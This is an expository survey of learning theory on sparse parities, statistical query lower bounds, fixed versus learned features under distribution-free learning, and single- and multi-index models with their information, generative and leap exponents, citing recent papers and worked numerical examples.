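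Some algorithms are faster than enumeration, but none removes k from the exponent. Chen and colleagues give one for low noise that takes about (ηd/k)^k steps, compared with about (d/k)^k for enumeration. For high noise, they simplify an algorithm by Gregory Valiant whose exponent is about 0.8k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives the best known time as 2^(d/log d), up to a constant in the exponent, when the noise rate is constant and k can be as large as d. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

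### Learning from averages

Elimination works with individual examples, while many other methods use only averages over the data. Michael Kearns introduced statistical query algorithms in the 1990s to study these methods. In each query, the algorithm chooses a tolerance τ and a function Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within τ of the average of Φ over all possible examples, which may be the least helpful number in that range. Enumeration can be done this way, using one query per subset to measure how often that subset's parity matches the label.

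Parities are hard for every algorithm of this kind. If we write a set bit as −1 and an unset bit as +1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Any two different parities are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over random inputs. A guess with four of the five relevant bits and one wrong bit therefore has no correlation with the label, just like a guess with all five wrong.

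The same fact limits more elaborate queries. Since y is always +1 or −1, any query can be rewritten as

Φ(x, y) = A(x) + y·B(x).

The average of A(x) does not depend on the relevant subset, while the average of y·B(x) is the correlation between B and the true parity. Because parities are orthogonal and B lies between −1 and 1, the squares of B's correlations with them sum to at most one. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with B. If the true parity is not among them, the average of A(x) is a permissible answer, and the learner rules out only those parities.

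With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, one query rules out at most 10,000 subsets, so 75 million subsets require at least about 7,500 queries. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries needed, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The number of queries times 1/τ² must be at least about the number of subsets, which is of order d^k for a fixed k.

### Gradient training on parities

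The gradient of a network's loss is an average over examples. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) therefore treat gradients as a special case of statistical queries, though they note that random sampling errors are milder than the worst-case errors in the lower bounds. Even when a partly correct guess has no correlation with the label, the first gradient contains a weak signal from the relevant bits.

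At the start of training, the gradient for a neuron's weight on bit i is roughly proportional to the average of y·x_i·g(x), where g is the slope of the neuron's activation function. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits; otherwise it gives a parity of k + 1 bits. So the weights on relevant bits have a different gradient from the others whenever g correlates differently with parities of k − 1 bits than with parities of k + 1 bits.

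If all the initial weights are +1 or −1, the function g correlates equally strongly with all parities of the same length. There are 3,921,225 parities of four bits out of 100, so each correlation is at most 1/√3,921,225, or about 0.0005. For six bits the limit is about 0.00003. Measuring an average precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.0005 takes around four million examples, although 31 examples contain all the necessary information.

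Barak and colleagues tested many networks on small cases, with 10, 20 or 30 bits of which two, three or four were relevant. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of examples. In each of their 15 main configurations, at least 20% of 25 runs at the best learning rate solved each case within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. None of a million runs finished much earlier than usual, which is evidence against the kind of random search that sometimes succeeds early. Barak and colleagues explain the delay by the difference in gradients, which steadily enlarges the relevant weights long before the error changes. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, though the power increased on larger cases.

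*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn k-sparse parities from about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The number of neurons is exponential in k but doesn't depend on d. The method uses only the signs of gradients and ignores gradients below a threshold, which removes most of the noise from irrelevant bits. Each example contributes d numbers to each neuron's gradient, so the total is about d^k, the same order as the lower bound for statistical queries. An earlier method it lists needs only about d examples but around e^d neurons and e^d steps. Extra neurons can also replace training steps. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network with on the order of d^(k−1) parameters can identify any k-bit parity from a single round of gradients.

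Learning can be hard even when the loss surface has no false minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) builds the parity of all d bits from a tree of small components and shows that poor local minima do not obstruct learning there. From one half-trained state, however, every downhill path is of order at least d/2, so the surface around that state is almost flat and the gradient gives very little indication of which way leads down.

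### When the relevant inputs show up separately

In sparse linear regression, the task is also to find which k of d inputs matter, but the label is now a weighted sum of the inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, with only k non-zero weights. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of y·x_i equals w_i. A learner can therefore recognise each relevant input without knowing the others.

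Among all the weights that fit the examples, a convex method for linear regression chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values, |w₁| + … + |w_d|. Minimising this sum tends to set many weights to zero, and linear programming can do it in polynomial time. For suitably random inputs, finding the k relevant ones among d takes about k·log(d/k) examples, up to a constant factor. With 100 inputs and five relevant ones, about 30 noiseless examples are usually enough. Parity needs nearly the same number, but no fast method is known for it at that sample size.

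The method works because weights can shrink gradually towards zero while the fit changes smoothly. Modulo 2, there is no useful way to partly include a bit in the subset. Chen and colleagues note that the two problems are closely related but say that the convex techniques do not carry over.

Changing the input distribution can also make parity easier to learn. Suppose each bit is −1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, so that its average is 1/2. With five relevant bits, the average of y·x_i is then (1/2)^4 = 0.0625 for a relevant bit and (1/2)^6 ≈ 0.016 for an irrelevant one. The learner can therefore find the relevant bits by computing 100 averages instead of trying 75 million subsets. About 30,000 examples are enough to classify all 100 bits as relevant or irrelevant with 95% confidence, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of bits.

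A different target can have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues compare two functions of four unknown bits:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

With the squared loss, a learner can find the bits of the first function one at a time. It finds x₁ from the first term, then uses x₁ to detect x₂ in the second term, and so on. This requires on the order of d queries. The second function has no terms with fewer than three bits, so the learner must find three at once, which requires on the order of d³ queries.

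However, that difficulty comes from the squared loss, whose gradients depend only on correlations with the label itself. The second function equals 4 only when all four relevant bits are +1. Among the examples with that label, the relevant bits are always +1 and the others are +1 half the time, so the learner can identify each relevant bit on its own. With the absolute loss, gradients can reflect such patterns, and about d queries are enough for this function as well. This doesn't work for parity, because every bit is +1 half the time among the examples with either label.

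### How many fixed features parities need

Suppose the learner may not adjust its features at all. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest number p for which some feature map φ with p features can represent every function h in the class as

h(x) = the sign of w·φ(x),

with a different weight vector w for each function. The features can be arbitrarily complicated, but they have to be the same for all the functions.

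For parities of any subset of d bits, p is exponential in d. There are 2^d such parities, all orthogonal, so Barron's argument about orthogonal waves also applies to them. A fixed feature map would need 2^99 features to capture even half of the squared length of the average parity of 100 bits.

This argument covers approximation in squared error. A linear classifier has an easier task because its output only needs the correct sign, however close to zero it is. A theorem of Jürgen Forster covers that case. The class can be written as a table of +1s and −1s, with a row for each parity and a column for each input. If p features are enough, some matrix of rank p has the same signs as the table. Forster showed that this rank must be large when the table's rows are nearly orthogonal, and for parities the bound is 2^(d/2). One hundred bits therefore require at least 2^50, or about 10^15, features.

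If features can depend on the relevant subset, a single one is enough to compute the parity. The feature cos(π·s), where s is the number of set bits in the subset, is +1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd. But gradient training is not known to find that feature efficiently for large subsets, and the statistical query bound suggests that it can't. Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly if there is no noise, but networks are not ordinarily trained that way. Parities therefore show that the best features can depend strongly on the target, but not that gradient training can find them when fixed features fail.

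### Requiring success on every distribution

Researchers have proved many advantages of trained networks over fixed features, but these proofs assume specific input distributions. The example of the biased bits shows why the distribution matters. It was possible that learned features do better only when the distribution provides helpful clues, and that the advantage disappears when the learner must succeed on every distribution.

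That requirement is demanding even for a problem with few relevant inputs. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its d inputs. There are about 3 × 10^17 candidate descriptions of 5-juntas on 100 bits, yet about 870 noiseless examples are enough for a 5% error on any distribution. Enumeration finds a good candidate in about d^k steps. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved that no algorithm, whether or not it relies on averages, can do much better in general if telling noisy linear equations modulo a large number from random ones takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, a common assumption in cryptography. For k = log d, enumeration has an exponent of order log d, and Vardi rules out any exponent that grows more slowly than log d/(log log d)².

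Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, compare learned features with fixed ones, which Vardi's theorem doesn't do, and find a serious limitation of distribution-free gradient training. They consider a model with p parameters that makes T updates from batches of examples and rounds its gradients to a precision c. If this training learns every function in a class to a small error on every input distribution, then for any prior over the class there is a way to draw random features such that, for most target functions drawn from the prior, a weighted sum of the features has a small error on any input distribution. The number of features in the sum is at most a polynomial in Tp/c².

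The proof first replaces gradient training with a statistical query algorithm that makes Tp queries. Because such an algorithm exists, the class can contain only a limited number of nearly uncorrelated functions, called its statistical query dimension. If this number is small, a simple predictor beats guessing on average. It draws a function g from the prior, checks g on one random example, and then uses g if it was right or its opposite if it was wrong. Boosting, a standard way of combining weak predictors, turns many such functions into an accurate weighted sum.

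Rounding is an essential condition. With batches of b examples and a precision finer than 1/(8b), gradients can carry information about individual examples. A specially built network can then simulate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, and so learn parities that have no small set of random features.

The polynomial bound is also very large, because the number of features in it is the statistical query dimension to the power 24.01. With 1,000 updates, 1,000 parameters and a precision of 0.1, Tp/c² is 10^8, and its 24.01th power is about 10^192. The theorem limits how fast the required number of features can grow, but it doesn't provide a practical substitute for training a network.

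### The open problem and its first answer

In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked two related questions. The first is whether a class must have a low dimension complexity if statistical queries can learn it on every distribution. The second is whether a linear model can learn anything that gradient descent can learn on every distribution using an ordinary network, meaning one not built to imitate other algorithms.

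*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, September 2026) answered no to the first question. The class divides the input into m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has an AND rule that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is yes if at least one block satisfies its rule. For m = 3, a target could be "in block 1, bit 2 is set and bit 5 is not; or in block 2, bit 1 is set; or in block 3, bits 4, 7 and 9 are set". The learner knows the blocks but not which bits matter in each.

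Each rule can require a bit to be set, require it to be unset or leave it out, so there are at most 3^(m³) targets. For m = 10, the finite-class bound gives about 22,000 examples for a 5% error. Fixed features do much worse as m grows. An earlier theorem by Razborov and Sherstov about tables of signs implies that the dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

Patel's learning algorithm first looks for a predictor slightly better than guessing. If one of the two answers is correct for more than 1/2 + 1/(10m) of the inputs, always giving that answer is good enough. Otherwise, the answer is yes for close to half of the inputs, so at least one of the m rules must hold for at least 1/(3m) of all inputs. That rule never holds when the correct answer is no, so answering yes exactly when it holds is correct for at least 1/2 + 1/(5m) of the inputs.

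Finding a rule nearly that good within one block is a separate learning problem. Other blocks also affect the labels, so there might be no AND rule that fits them perfectly. An algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren solves this problem with about 2^(N^(1/3)) queries for N bits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A block has m² bits, so it needs about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries. Boosting then combines the weak predictors, and the total number of queries keeps the same form. For large m this is far below 2^(cm), but the algorithm is not a neural network.

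### Barzilai's two-stage network

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) shows that a two-layer network can learn the same class on every distribution with similar resources. Each block has its own group of hidden neurons, which compute max(0, w·x + b) on the block's m² bits and their negations. In every example, exactly m² of these 2m² inputs, called literals, equal 1, because exactly one of each bit and its negation is 1.

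The first stage updates the hidden layer once. Before computing the gradient, the algorithm adds separate random noise to each neuron's constant b for each example in the batch. It then moves each hidden weight by 1 in the direction that reduces the loss, or leaves it unchanged if the gradient is zero.

For most neurons the result is useless, but for a few, the noise happens to be high on a small set of yes examples and low on all the others. Such a neuron is active only on that set, so only those examples affect its update. Every literal that is active in at least one of them gains a weight of 1, while the remaining literals, the set Z, keep their tiny initial weights. Exactly m² literals are active in every input. Adding 1 for each active literal outside Z is therefore the same as starting from m² and subtracting 1 for each active literal in Z, so the neuron now counts the active literals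 in Z.

This count helps check the block's AND rule. Suppose the rule requires bit 2 to be set and bit 5 to be unset, and every example in the small set satisfies it. The literals "bit 2 is unset" and "bit 5 is set" are then inactive in every example, so both are in Z. Any new input that breaks the rule activates at least one of them. But Z may also contain literals that are unrelated to the rule and were inactive by coincidence, so a positive count doesn't prove that an input breaks the rule.

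Barzilai's proof limits this problem with a cutoff r. It starts with an empty set of examples, for which Z contains all 2m² literals. Whenever the batch contains an example that satisfies the rule but has more than r active literals in Z, the proof adds it to the set. Each addition removes more than r literals from Z, so the process stops after at most 2m²/(r + 1) additions. With high probability, almost all new inputs that satisfy the rule then have at most r active literals in Z. The training algorithm doesn't make this selection, but the hidden layer is so wide that, for each block, the noise almost certainly selects a suitable set for some neurons.

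A combination of counters with different constants can reject inputs that break more than r conditions. The remaining inputs break between 0 and r conditions, and the network must separate those that break none from the rest. A polynomial of degree about √r, up to a logarithmic factor, can do this. A weighted sum of the neurons can form that polynomial because their small random initial weights vary from neuron to neuron.

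The second stage freezes the hidden layer and fits only the output weights, using one fresh example at a time. This problem is convex, so stochastic gradient descent gets close to the best combination. One good combination adds up the approximations for all m rules, doubles the sum and subtracts 1, which gives about −1 if no rule holds and at least about 1 if any does.

The cutoff r determines the cost. A small r requires the noise to select more examples at once, and the width needed to make this likely has a logarithm of order m²/r. A large r requires a polynomial of higher degree, which adds about √r to the logarithm of the width. The two are equal when r = m^(4/3), where both are m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, for instance, r is 10,000, the set contains at most 199 examples, and m^(2/3) is 100. For an error of at most ε, the total training time is at most

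exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)),

where C is a constant. The number of fixed features needed is at least 2^(cm), so for large enough m the network's training time is far smaller. This answers the second question as well, if the network counts as ordinary.

### Reconciling the two results

Barzilai's theorem may seem to contradict the one by Karchmer and Malach, but they measure different things.

| | Barzilai and Patel | Karchmer and Malach |
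|---|---|---|
| Which functions the features must cover | Every function in the class | Most functions drawn from a chosen prior |
| Accuracy | Correct on every input | A small error on each input distribution |
| Feature map | One fixed map | Drawn at random, with a small error on average |
| Features for the OR of ANDs | At least 2^(cm) | At most exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent |

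The last entry in the right-hand column follows from combining two of the results. Patel's algorithm implies that the statistical query dimension of the class is at most about 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Raising this to the power 24.01 only multiplies the exponent by a constant. By Karchmer and Malach's theorem, random features can therefore approximate most functions in the class with a complexity of the same form as the network's training time. The network's proven advantage is over features that must represent every function without error, although the network itself may make errors on a share ε of the inputs.

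These measures can differ enormously. Karchmer and Malach describe another class of functions on n bits whose dimension complexity is at least exponential in n^(1/4). Yet the number of random features needed for an error of ε is only of order 1/ε, regardless of n. So when small errors are acceptable, a large dimension complexity is weak evidence that fixed features will perform badly.

The gap is also small by the standards of complexity theory. If training the network is limited to R steps, the number of fixed features is at least R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3). This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in R but is much smaller than an exponential. Ignoring constants, the power is about 3.5 when R is 10^18 and reaches 10 only when R is about 10^434.

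The proof guarantees an advantage only at impractically large sizes. With the constants C and c set to one and an error of 5%, the bound on training time drops below 2^m only above about 430 million blocks, when each input has nearly 10^26 bits. The true constants are less favourable, since the one that sets the hidden layer's width in the proof is at least 960³, or almost 900 million. An advantage may appear at smaller sizes, because the calculation compares an upper bound on training time with a lower bound on the number of features.

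Several parts of the training are also unusual. The division into blocks is built into the network, the hidden layer gets only one update, and the useful neurons depend on injected noise and an enormous width. The number of examples used in the second stage also grows with this width, although on the order of m³ examples would be enough to identify a good predictor. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the added noise, can achieve a comparable advantage on every distribution.

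## Finding a few hidden directions

A label may depend on a weighted sum of all the inputs rather than on a few of them. Suppose a grower takes 1,000 soil measurements, and germination depends on one weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The grower can't drop any measurement, but knowing the weights would let the grower replace the 1,000 numbers with one. There are far too many possible weightings to try them all, although a moderate amount of data is enough to tell them apart. Whether a fast method can find the right weights from that data depends mainly on how the label varies with the sum.

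### Counting directions

In a single-index model, the label is

y = g(w·x) + noise,

where x is the list of d inputs, w is an unknown list of d weights and w·x is the weighted sum. The weights define a direction in the input space, and we can take w to have length one. The function g is the link function. A multi-index model has r hidden directions, and its label depends only on the r sums w₁·x to w_r·x. Recursive feature machines look for such directions in the slopes of a fitted predictor.

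Most of the theory assumes that the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The sum z = w·x then has the same distribution for every w, so the learner can't find the hidden direction from the inputs alone and has to use the labels.

To count the candidates, we can choose a finite set of points such that every direction lies within 0.5 of one of them. In 1,000 dimensions, 5^1000 points are enough, or about 10^699. The formula for imperfect fit depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 1,600. If the labels are yes or no, the formula gives about 320,000 examples to measure every candidate's error to within 0.05, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that exhaustive search can find w to within an error ε from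 on the order of d/ε² examples.

Exhaustive search would have to check all 10^699 points. Random guessing is also impractical, because a random direction in 1,000 dimensions has a correlation of 0.5 or more with w less than once in 10^60 attempts.

### What a fixed kernel needs

A rotation-invariant kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel with a single width, depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it can't favour any direction. Suppose the label is a cubic polynomial of z. In terms of 1,000 input coordinates, it has 167,167,000 terms of degree three, such as x₁³ and x₁x₂x₃. Their coefficients all follow from the 1,000 weights in w, but a method using this kernel can't exploit that and has to fit them as if they were unrelated.

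The argument about Barron's orthogonal waves also applies to kernel regression. With n examples, kernel regression always returns a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and these functions don't depend on the labels. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, n such functions capture on average at most about n/167,000,000 of the squared size of the target's cubic part. For a million examples, that is at most about 0.6%.

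In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved the general result for inputs on a sphere. In d dimensions, with well over d^k examples but well under d^(k+1), regression with a rotation-invariant kernel learns the part of the target with degree at most k and essentially nothing else. For example, with 1,000 dimensions and ten million examples, it learns the quadratic part but not the cubic part. For inputs that are independent random bits, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) cite a similar bound for every kernel in *SGD learning on neural networks*. Under that bound, learning a target of degree D that depends on a few bits takes on the order of d^D examples or features.

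Neural networks can run into the same limit. In lazy training, the inner weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network behaves like a fixed kernel. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) shows that lazy training fails on ridge functions, also called single-index targets.

### The information exponent

A network can need far less data when its inner weights are trained instead of fixed. The simplest case is a single neuron, g(θ·x), that starts with a random direction θ and updates it by stochastic gradient descent, using each example once. The correlation between θ and the hidden direction w, m = θ·w, starts at about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000 inputs, and training has to raise it to 1.

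How fast m grows depends on the information exponent, which is defined using the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. If z has a standard normal distribution, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the label times the Hermite polynomial of degree k has a non-zero average.

For example, if y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. The average of y·(z² − 1) is also zero, because odd powers of z average to zero. The average of y·(z³ − 3z) is 6, so the information exponent is 3. For y = z³, the exponent is 1, because the average of y·z is 3.

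When m is small, the expected loss falls in proportion to m^k, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). With d = 1,000 inputs, the slope at the start of training is about 1,000 times smaller for k = 3 than for k = 1. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data it takes to detect such a slope. The gradient from one example has a length of about √d and points in an almost random direction. Its component along w is only about d^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging over n examples gives a gradient whose correlation with w is about √n·d^(−k/2). This exceeds the 1/√d correlation of a random direction only if n is above d^(k−1), which is a million for k = 3 and d = 1,000.

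Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that this is the correct order for training with one pass over the data. Up to logarithmic factors, training needs order d examples when the exponent k is 1 or 2, and order d^(k−1) when k is larger. For exponents of 2 or more, the initial search uses almost all the data. Once m reaches any fixed positive level, training needs only about d more examples.

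### The generative exponent

The squared loss causes the difficulty with z³ − 3z, as it did in one of the earlier four-bit examples, and a simple change to the labels removes it. The polynomial exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so the learner can select the examples with labels above 2 and average their inputs. This average has a component of about 2.4 along w and close to zero along any given direction perpendicular to w. About 2.3% of examples have labels above 2, so the learner gets about 1,000 of them from 44,000 examples, and their average has a correlation of about 0.92 with w.

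The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 1 for z³ − 3z. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that it is at most 2 for polynomials, and that it is 2 only for even polynomials, for which w and −w give the same labels.

Some other functions are much harder, such as y = z²·e^(−z²), which has a generative exponent of 4. Every label below the maximum comes from two possible sizes of z, one below 1 and one above. Their probabilities make z² − 1 average to exactly zero for each label. No transformation of the label therefore correlates with z² − 1, and the first informative average involves the Hermite polynomial of degree four.

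Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent s is at least 2, statistical query algorithms that make polynomially many queries need on the order of d^(s/2) examples. They also gave a fast algorithm that succeeds with that many. The table lists the number of examples needed for four targets, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Rotation-invariant kernel | One-pass gradient descent | Best statistical query method |
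|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d | d |
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d³ | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²·e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | more than any fixed power of d | d³ | d² |

Exhaustive search needs on the order of d examples in every row, so only the last row has a gap between the number of examples it needs and the number these fast methods need. A learner can narrow the gap by running longer. For an exponent of 4, a second lower bound suggests that a learner with half the data needs polynomials of twice the degree, which roughly squares the running time.

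The lower bound doesn't cover every fast algorithm. For some periodic link functions with noiseless labels, methods based on lattice reduction, an algebraic technique, succeed with far fewer examples. Gaussian elimination is a similar exception for parities.

### Reaching the lower bound with a network

A network can transform labels without anyone choosing the transformation, for example when it takes two gradient steps on the same batch. The first step adds a multiple of yᵢ·xᵢ to the weights for each example i, so on the second step the neuron's input for that example has shifted by an amount proportional to yᵢ. The second gradient therefore contains a nonlinear function of the label, which can have a lower information exponent than the label itself. Changing the loss function has a similar effect, as the absolute loss did for functions of a few bits. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*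 (2026) compares one-pass training, which needs d^(k−1) examples, with a method by Chen and Meka that transforms the labels and needs only about d examples for any polynomial link.

When the generative exponent s is above 2, the gradient is still too noisy even after the labels are transformed. Chen, Wu and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging each neuron's gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of its weights. They also choose an activation function without low-degree terms, which would add noise but no information. With these changes, a two-layer network learns the hidden direction from about d^(s/2) examples for every s, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations on z²·e^(−z²) with 37 to 122 inputs, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts.

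The method requires knowing s in advance. If only k of the weights in w are non-zero, and k is much smaller than √d, a variant that uses this sparsity needs about k^s examples. For s = 4, k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, that is 10,000 examples instead of a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The leap exponent

With several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. The leap exponent measures how much the learner must find at once. For a function of bits, write the function as a sum of products and put the products in the order that keeps the largest number of new bits in any product as small as possible. That number is the leap. For

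x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇

the first product introduces one bit, the second two and the third four, so the leap is 4. For normally distributed inputs, the products consist of Hermite polynomials, and each new direction counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks learn almost all functions of leap L in about d^(L−1) steps of one-pass gradient descent, or d steps if L is 1. Adding a term to a target can therefore make it easier to learn. A product of eight bits would take about d⁷ steps, but adding the product of the first four bits to the target would reduce this to about d³.

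They tested this on 100 random bits with the target

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄,

where x₁⋯x₅ is the product of the first five bits. The network had 300 neurons, and both layers trained at the same time. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus in between. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, the next two in about d³ each and the last, which adds five new bits, in about d⁴, or 100 million. There are about 4.4 × 10^16 products of 14 bits out of 100, and a fixed kernel would have to allow for all of them. The theorem behind the conjecture covers only two-layer networks, a limited class of functions and a modified form of gradient descent.

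Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, combine this idea with label transformations. Once the learner has found some directions, it treats the input's coordinates along them as part of the label and looks for the next ones. The generative leap exponent is the highest order the learner needs at any stage. They prove that methods based on low-degree polynomials need about d^(k/2) examples when the exponent is k, or about d if k is below 2, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound.

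The exponent is r for the sign of the product z₁z₂⋯z_r, which is a parity for normally distributed inputs. It is at most 2 for polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and networks built from max(0, z), so on the order of d examples are enough for these. Even a high exponent drops to at most 2, with probability one, if a random linear transformation mixes the hidden sums before they enter the link function. This suggests that very hard targets are rare, but it gives no guarantee for a target with an exact symmetry, such as parity.

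### How many examples per input

These exponents give only the order of growth, and the constants can matter a great deal. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates the threshold for two-layer networks as a number of examples per input dimension. For y = z² without noise, a well-designed spectral method, which estimates w from the eigenvectors of a matrix, needs 0.5 examples per dimension to find a direction clearly correlated with w. Montanari and Wang predict that a single neuron with a random start needs about 6.0, so with 1,000 input dimensions it would need about 6,000 examples instead of 500.

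They checked this prediction by training such a neuron on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 inputs, with 60 trials at each setting. They counted a trial as a success if the correlation with w reached 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around the predicted threshold. Starting from the spectral estimate instead of a random direction reduced the number of inputs needed about fivefold.

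The calculation also explains what the neuron does during training. For z², no transformation of the label correlates with z on average, so after any fixed number of steps the weights are still almost orthogonal to w. Further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Above the threshold, but not below it, the Hessian has a direction of downward curvature that correlates with w, and gradient descent can follow it.

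This can produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. In Montanari and Wang's simulation with 5,000 inputs and 87,500 examples, the neuron's training loss fell early, while its test loss stayed near its starting value and dropped only later. The delay grows as the amount of data decreases toward the threshold. Montanari and Wang proved the result about the Hessian, but they used a heuristic argument and simulations to connect it to the later course of training.

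Their analysis shows when a network starts to find a direction, but not whether it then learns to predict accurately. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can do so when the link is a polynomial of fixed degree. The network can reach a test error close to zero with about d examples and d² computing steps, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Just reading d examples of d numbers each takes d² steps, so there is little room for improvement.

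Early in training, each gradient step approximately multiplies a neuron's weights by a matrix whose largest eigenvalues belong to the hidden directions. Repeated steps suppress the noise, but also every hidden direction except the strongest. Suppose two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and noise has eigenvalues up to 0.3. After 10 steps, the weaker direction has shrunk to 11% relative to the stronger one, and the noise to at most 0.0006%. After 50 steps, the weaker direction is at 0.0014%, and the network has effectively lost it. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the first layer at an intermediate point and then fit the second layer, which is a convex problem. Their proof requires all hidden directions to appear in the matrix at once, so it doesn't cover targets in which one direction becomes visible only after the learner has found another.

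### Correlated inputs

Independent inputs with equal variances are a difficult case, because nothing in the inputs points to the hidden directions. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, allow inputs with any covariance, as long as extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. In their analysis, an effective dimension replaces d:

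effective dimension = total variance of the inputs / average variance along the hidden directions.

For 1,000 independent inputs with equal variances, the ratio of the total variance to the variance along the hidden direction is 1,000. If the hidden direction has a variance of 100 and the 999 directions at right angles to it each have a variance of 0.1, the ratio is about 2. If the hidden direction is instead one of those with a variance of 0.1, the ratio is about 2,000, twice the number of inputs. Low-dimensional data therefore help only if the label depends on the directions in which the data vary most.

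The network has two layers and many neurons, and the training algorithm adds random noise to every gradient step. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to the effective dimension, up to logarithmic factors. This is true for any generative exponent, provided the link function doesn't change too abruptly. The network therefore needs about as little data as exhaustive search, even for z²·e^(−z²).

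The noise lets the weights escape from poor solutions, but training can take a lot of computing time because the bounds on the number of neurons and steps grow exponentially with the effective dimension. If we set the constants to one, the exponential factor is about 500 million for an effective dimension of 20 and about 10^434 for 1,000. The lower bound for statistical query methods implies that they cannot avoid long computing times when the generative exponent is high. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also show that restricting the weights to a sphere can give polynomial time, but for multi-index models their conditions require the number of hidden directions to grow with d.

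Learning can take even fewer examples when many inputs are noisy copies of the same few quantities. In Cornacchia and Massoulié's *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label is any function of N hidden bits, and each of the d inputs is one of those bits multiplied by random noise. Genes that a few biological programs switch on and off together are one example. If the total signal grows in proportion to d, the number of examples a two-layer network needs grows only as a power of log d.

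Suppose the input consists of 200 copies of each of five hidden bits, each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and the label is the parity of the five bits. If the label were instead a parity of five directions in d = 1,000 independent normal inputs, the generative leap would give a sample size on the order of d^2.5, or about 32 million examples. With the copied bits, a learner can recover each hidden bit almost exactly from its copies, and then has only 32 combinations to learn.

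However, this problem can also be solved without learned features. Two inputs with the same hidden bits differ in about 180 of the 1,000 places, while two that disagree on one hidden bit differ in about 308. The nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore succeed once it has seen every combination of hidden bits, which takes about 200 examples. The theorem shows that gradient training can exploit such correlations, but in this example a fixed measure of distance can too.

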